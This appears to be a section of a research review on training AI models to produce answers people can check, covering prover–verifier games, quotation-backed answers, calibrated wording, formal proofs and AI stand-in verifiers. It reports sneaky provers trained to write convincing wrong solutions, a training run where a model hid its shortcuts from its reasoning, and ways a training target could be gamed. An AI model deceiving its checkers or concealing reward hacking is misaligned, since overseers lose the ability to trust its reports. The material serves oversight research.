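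The verifier needed about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

### The test with people and the legibility tax

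Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that were easy for a small model to check were also easy for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements after dropping four people who did no better than chance. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so someone who accepted every solution would have been right about 50% of the time.

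Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the model's solutions from before this training, even though the model now solved many more problems. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many mistakes with solutions from the model trained only for correctness as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

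The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Contractors got worse at judging these solutions in later rounds, which is consistent with the mistakes becoming subtler.

Training the prover to give answers that were easier to check made it less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

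A simple calculation suggests that easier checking may not justify this much loss of accuracy. Suppose people misjudge 20% of the accuracy-only model's solutions and 10% of the checkable model's, with the same rates for right and wrong solutions. For 100 problems, the results would be as follows:

| | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable too |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 64 | 54 |
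| Wrong solutions accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Right solutions rejected | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 16 | 36 |

The user of the checkable model would be no safer, because they would miss errors half as often but the model would make twice as many. They would also end up with 10 fewer right solutions. They would save some time on each check, but the method would be much more attractive if it reduced the model's accuracy less.

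### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected their method overstated the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another turn its work into a proof people can follow.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier and had to keep the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator instead had to write convincing solutions with a wrong answer. They gave it the right answer so that it could avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

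The translator must keep the solver's answer in its write-up, even when that answer is wrong. Rewarding it for being convincing in those cases would teach it to disguise the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee therefore reversed the reward when the solver was wrong, so a more convincing write-up scored lower.

| Model | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
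| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the two were bound to have nearly the same accuracy. Kim and Lee needed to test whether the rewritten solutions were easier for people to check, but they didn't. They say only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done unusually badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof.

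The distinction matters because a tidy write-up can make a wrong answer harder to catch. About 43% of the answers in this system were wrong, and the translator kept the wrong answer in nearly all of those write-ups. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a separate model also wrote explanations for answers it hadn't produced, and people caught slightly fewer errors than with no explanation. Unlike that model, Kim and Lee's translator had an incentive not to hide mistakes, but only a test with people could show whether that is enough to avoid the same result.

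A separate translator also lets developers train the write-up without putting pressure on the model's private reasoning. Google described what such pressure can do in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

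Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning. Prover–verifier training carries a similar risk if it applies to the model's reasoning, as Kirchner and colleagues themselves noted. Keeping the reasoning separate from the polished write-up reduces the risk, but a reader can then learn little from the write-up about how the model reached its answer. That is a problem if she is trying to find out whether the model took a shortcut, though not if she only needs to check the argument and can check every step.

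### Quotations and calibrated wording

Other training methods aim at particular features of an answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that backs its answers with exact quotations from web pages. The researchers trained it on people's ratings of whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

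A quotation saves the user from searching a long source for the right sentence, which is a large part of the work of checking. But the ratings measure how often the answers seemed well supported, and they don't measure how many errors a user would catch with the quotation in front of her. An exact quotation can also mislead. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supplied a quotation about the company's slogan.

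In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in the paragraphs it wrote, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model received a higher reward when those probabilities turned out to be good. In tests that included human readers, this training made readers' probabilities better calibrated than training for factual accuracy did, with about the same accuracy.

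The method relies on a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward for honest probabilities. One such rule sets the reward to the logarithm of the probability given to whatever turns out to be true. If a claim is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average reward of −0.61, while stating 95% gives −0.93.

A rule like this rewards discrimination as well as calibration. The chatbot from "Does stated confidence help?" is right 80% of the time. If it marks every answer 80%, its average score is −0.50. If it accurately marks half of its answers 98% and the other half 62%, its score rises to −0.38, although both sets of marks are perfectly calibrated.

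Neither project measured how often people caught deliberately planted errors, so it isn't clear how much either kind of training would help them notice a particular mistake.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, a program can check the argument instead of a person. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, so a model can't get a faulty proof accepted by writing persuasively. But such proofs have taken a lot of work to write. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took about 20 person-years.

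AI has made this far less work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs that made the property false.

A person still has to check that the proof is about the right thing. One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input is below a set size. Someone who read only "formally verified" might wrongly assume that the library always gives correct results, or that the guarantee covers larger inputs.

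A simpler case is a program that sorts a list. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement to be proved also needs to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A proof assistant won't detect the omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid.

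Formal statements are usually much shorter than their proofs, so this saves real work, but the statements can still be hard to judge. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught only 49% of the incorrect statements, even when the statement was a single line of code. When a proof is easy to check, getting the statement right matters more, and people seem to need help with that.

### AI stand-ins for human checkers

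Most of these training methods need far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use an AI in place of the human reader. This works only if what makes an answer easier for the AI to check also makes it easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that this was true for school maths.

A September 2026 experiment shows how the two can differ. Chen and colleagues gave five language models restaurant recommendations to accept or reject, along with customer reviews and, in most cases, a trace of the steps that another AI claimed to have taken. The traces for right and wrong recommendations came from the same template. These are the combined results when the reviews had no restaurant names attached.

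| Trace shown to the AI checkers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, with a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

A negative c means the checker leans towards rejecting. The AI checkers caught almost every error whatever they saw, but they rejected many more correct recommendations when the trace was elaborate. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people rejected fewer correct answers when they saw a full reasoning trace. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different, but assuming that people and AI checkers respond to detail in the same way would be risky.

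The models' most common stated reason for rejecting a correct recommendation was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review removed this complaint and lowered the false alarm rate considerably. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the model that reacted most strongly, the rate fell from 96% to 65% with the most elaborate trace. But longer traces still led three of the five models to reject more correct recommendations. The rate barely changed for the other two, both versions of Claude Opus.

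If a developer used one of the three susceptible models as the verifier, training would favour answers that leave out steps, since these would pass more often. People would find such answers harder to check, because missing steps are the flaw that Park and colleagues' participants were worst at noticing.

This worry may not apply to every prover–verifier game. Chen and colleagues used ready-made models with written instructions, but Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on thousands of examples with known answers. That training should correct a general tendency to reject. The errors in the restaurant task were always visible in the reviews, so the experiment can't show how a long trace affects AI checkers when a mistake is hard to find. Developers can easily run the same test on their own verifier by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the amount of detail.

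### When the human checker makes mistakes

Even when an answer is ideal for checking, the reader may get tired or misread a line. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their model, a person questions an AI about a claim through a series of small checks. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or if she runs out of rounds.

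More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose the checks are independent and a false claim passes each one half the time, including passes caused by the person's mistakes. (The proofs by Zhang and colleagues don't require independence.) The table shows how often the person would accept true and false claims.

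| Checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted, if it passes 98% of checks | True claim accepted, if it passes 90% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 35% |

Five checks work well for the careful reader, but with the same five the less careful reader rejects about four in ten true claims. She would do better with checks simple enough to carry out reliably, even if she needs more of them.

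Only some problems have a check that catches any false claim at least half the time. Freivalds' test is one such check, for the product of two large grids of numbers. The checker multiplies the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones. The checker then multiplies the second grid by the same column, multiplies the first grid by the result, and compares the two final columns. This takes less work than redoing the whole multiplication, and if the product is wrong anywhere, the columns differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks can meet their error limits when redoing the multiplication with the same effort can't, though they had to assume how demanding each task is for a person.

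Ordinary spot checks are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with many requirements, where someone checks one at random. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks just one, a single check has a 5% chance of finding the conflict. To reach 95%, the organiser would have to check 19 of the 20. Splitting an answer into small steps therefore makes each step easier to check but doesn't by itself reduce how many need checking. Ideally, training would teach models to present answers in a form where a mistake anywhere is likely to show up in whichever check the reader makes.

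The analysis does not estimate how reliable people are. Its simulations used a second language model in place of the person, and answers that passed questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### A possible training target

The experiments on people suggest a more direct target than approval or an AI verifier's score. What follows is an inference from those experiments, since none of these researchers trained a model this way. Developers could reward the kind of answer that lets people catch the most seeded errors per minute of checking, at a fixed false alarm rate:

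$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{catch rate when the false alarm rate is 10\%}}{\text{average minutes spent checking an answer}}$$

Fixing the false alarm rate prevents a model from improving its score just by making readers suspicious of everything. To measure the catch rate at that false alarm rate, researchers could ask people to rate how suspicious they are of each answer, then count the most suspicious ratings as rejections, setting the cut-off so that 10% of correct answers are rejected. Dividing by time accounts for the effort of checking, which largely determines whether people check at all (see "Why are mistakes missed, and when do people check at all?").

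In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people checked facts that an AI had taken from news articles. The third column below uses each group's d′ to estimate what its catch rate would have been at a 10% false alarm rate.

| What people saw | Actual catch rate | Estimated catch rate at 10% false alarms | Minutes per entry | Score (percentage points per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 76% | 0.76 | 99 |
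| Three passages | 81% | 72% | 0.55 | 131 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 71% | 0.42 | 167 |

The AI explanation scores highest, even though people who saw it missed more than half of the errors. These people were strongly biased toward accepting answers. Holding the false alarm rate constant removes that bias from the score, but real users would still have it. The target therefore needs a second condition, such as an actual catch rate of at least 70% among people who set their own threshold. With that condition added, the source passages rank first.

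A minimum catch rate also prevents the score from favouring answers that people only skim. Without one, catching 20% of errors in five seconds would score 240 points per minute, compared with 80 for catching 80% in a minute.

Training could exploit the target in other ways:

- **Repetition.** Researchers might seed an error by changing one number in a finished answer. A model could then score well by stating every number twice, because the changed number would contradict the other one. When the model makes a mistake of its own, it would repeat the same wrong number, and readers would see no contradiction.
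- **Saying less.** Short, vague answers contain little to check. The score would need to count missing information as an error, and developers would have to measure accuracy separately.
- **Familiar errors.** If the seeded errors are mostly wrong dates and sums, training will make those easy to spot and may do nothing for a misleading summary or a missing exception. Part of the test should use mistakes that models made naturally and experts found later.
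- **Quirks of a stand-in.** If an AI plays the reader during training, the model may learn whatever suits that AI, as with the checkers that preferred shorter traces.

Testing on people would be practical as an occasional check but not at every step of training. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 400 judgements of wrong answers for each version of the model. With an equal number of right answers mixed in and 30 seconds per judgement, comparing two versions would take about 13 hours of people's time, or more if each person judges many answers. A training run can involve many thousands of answers, so an AI reader would have to do most of the scoring, and the human tests would show whether its scores still matched what people catch.
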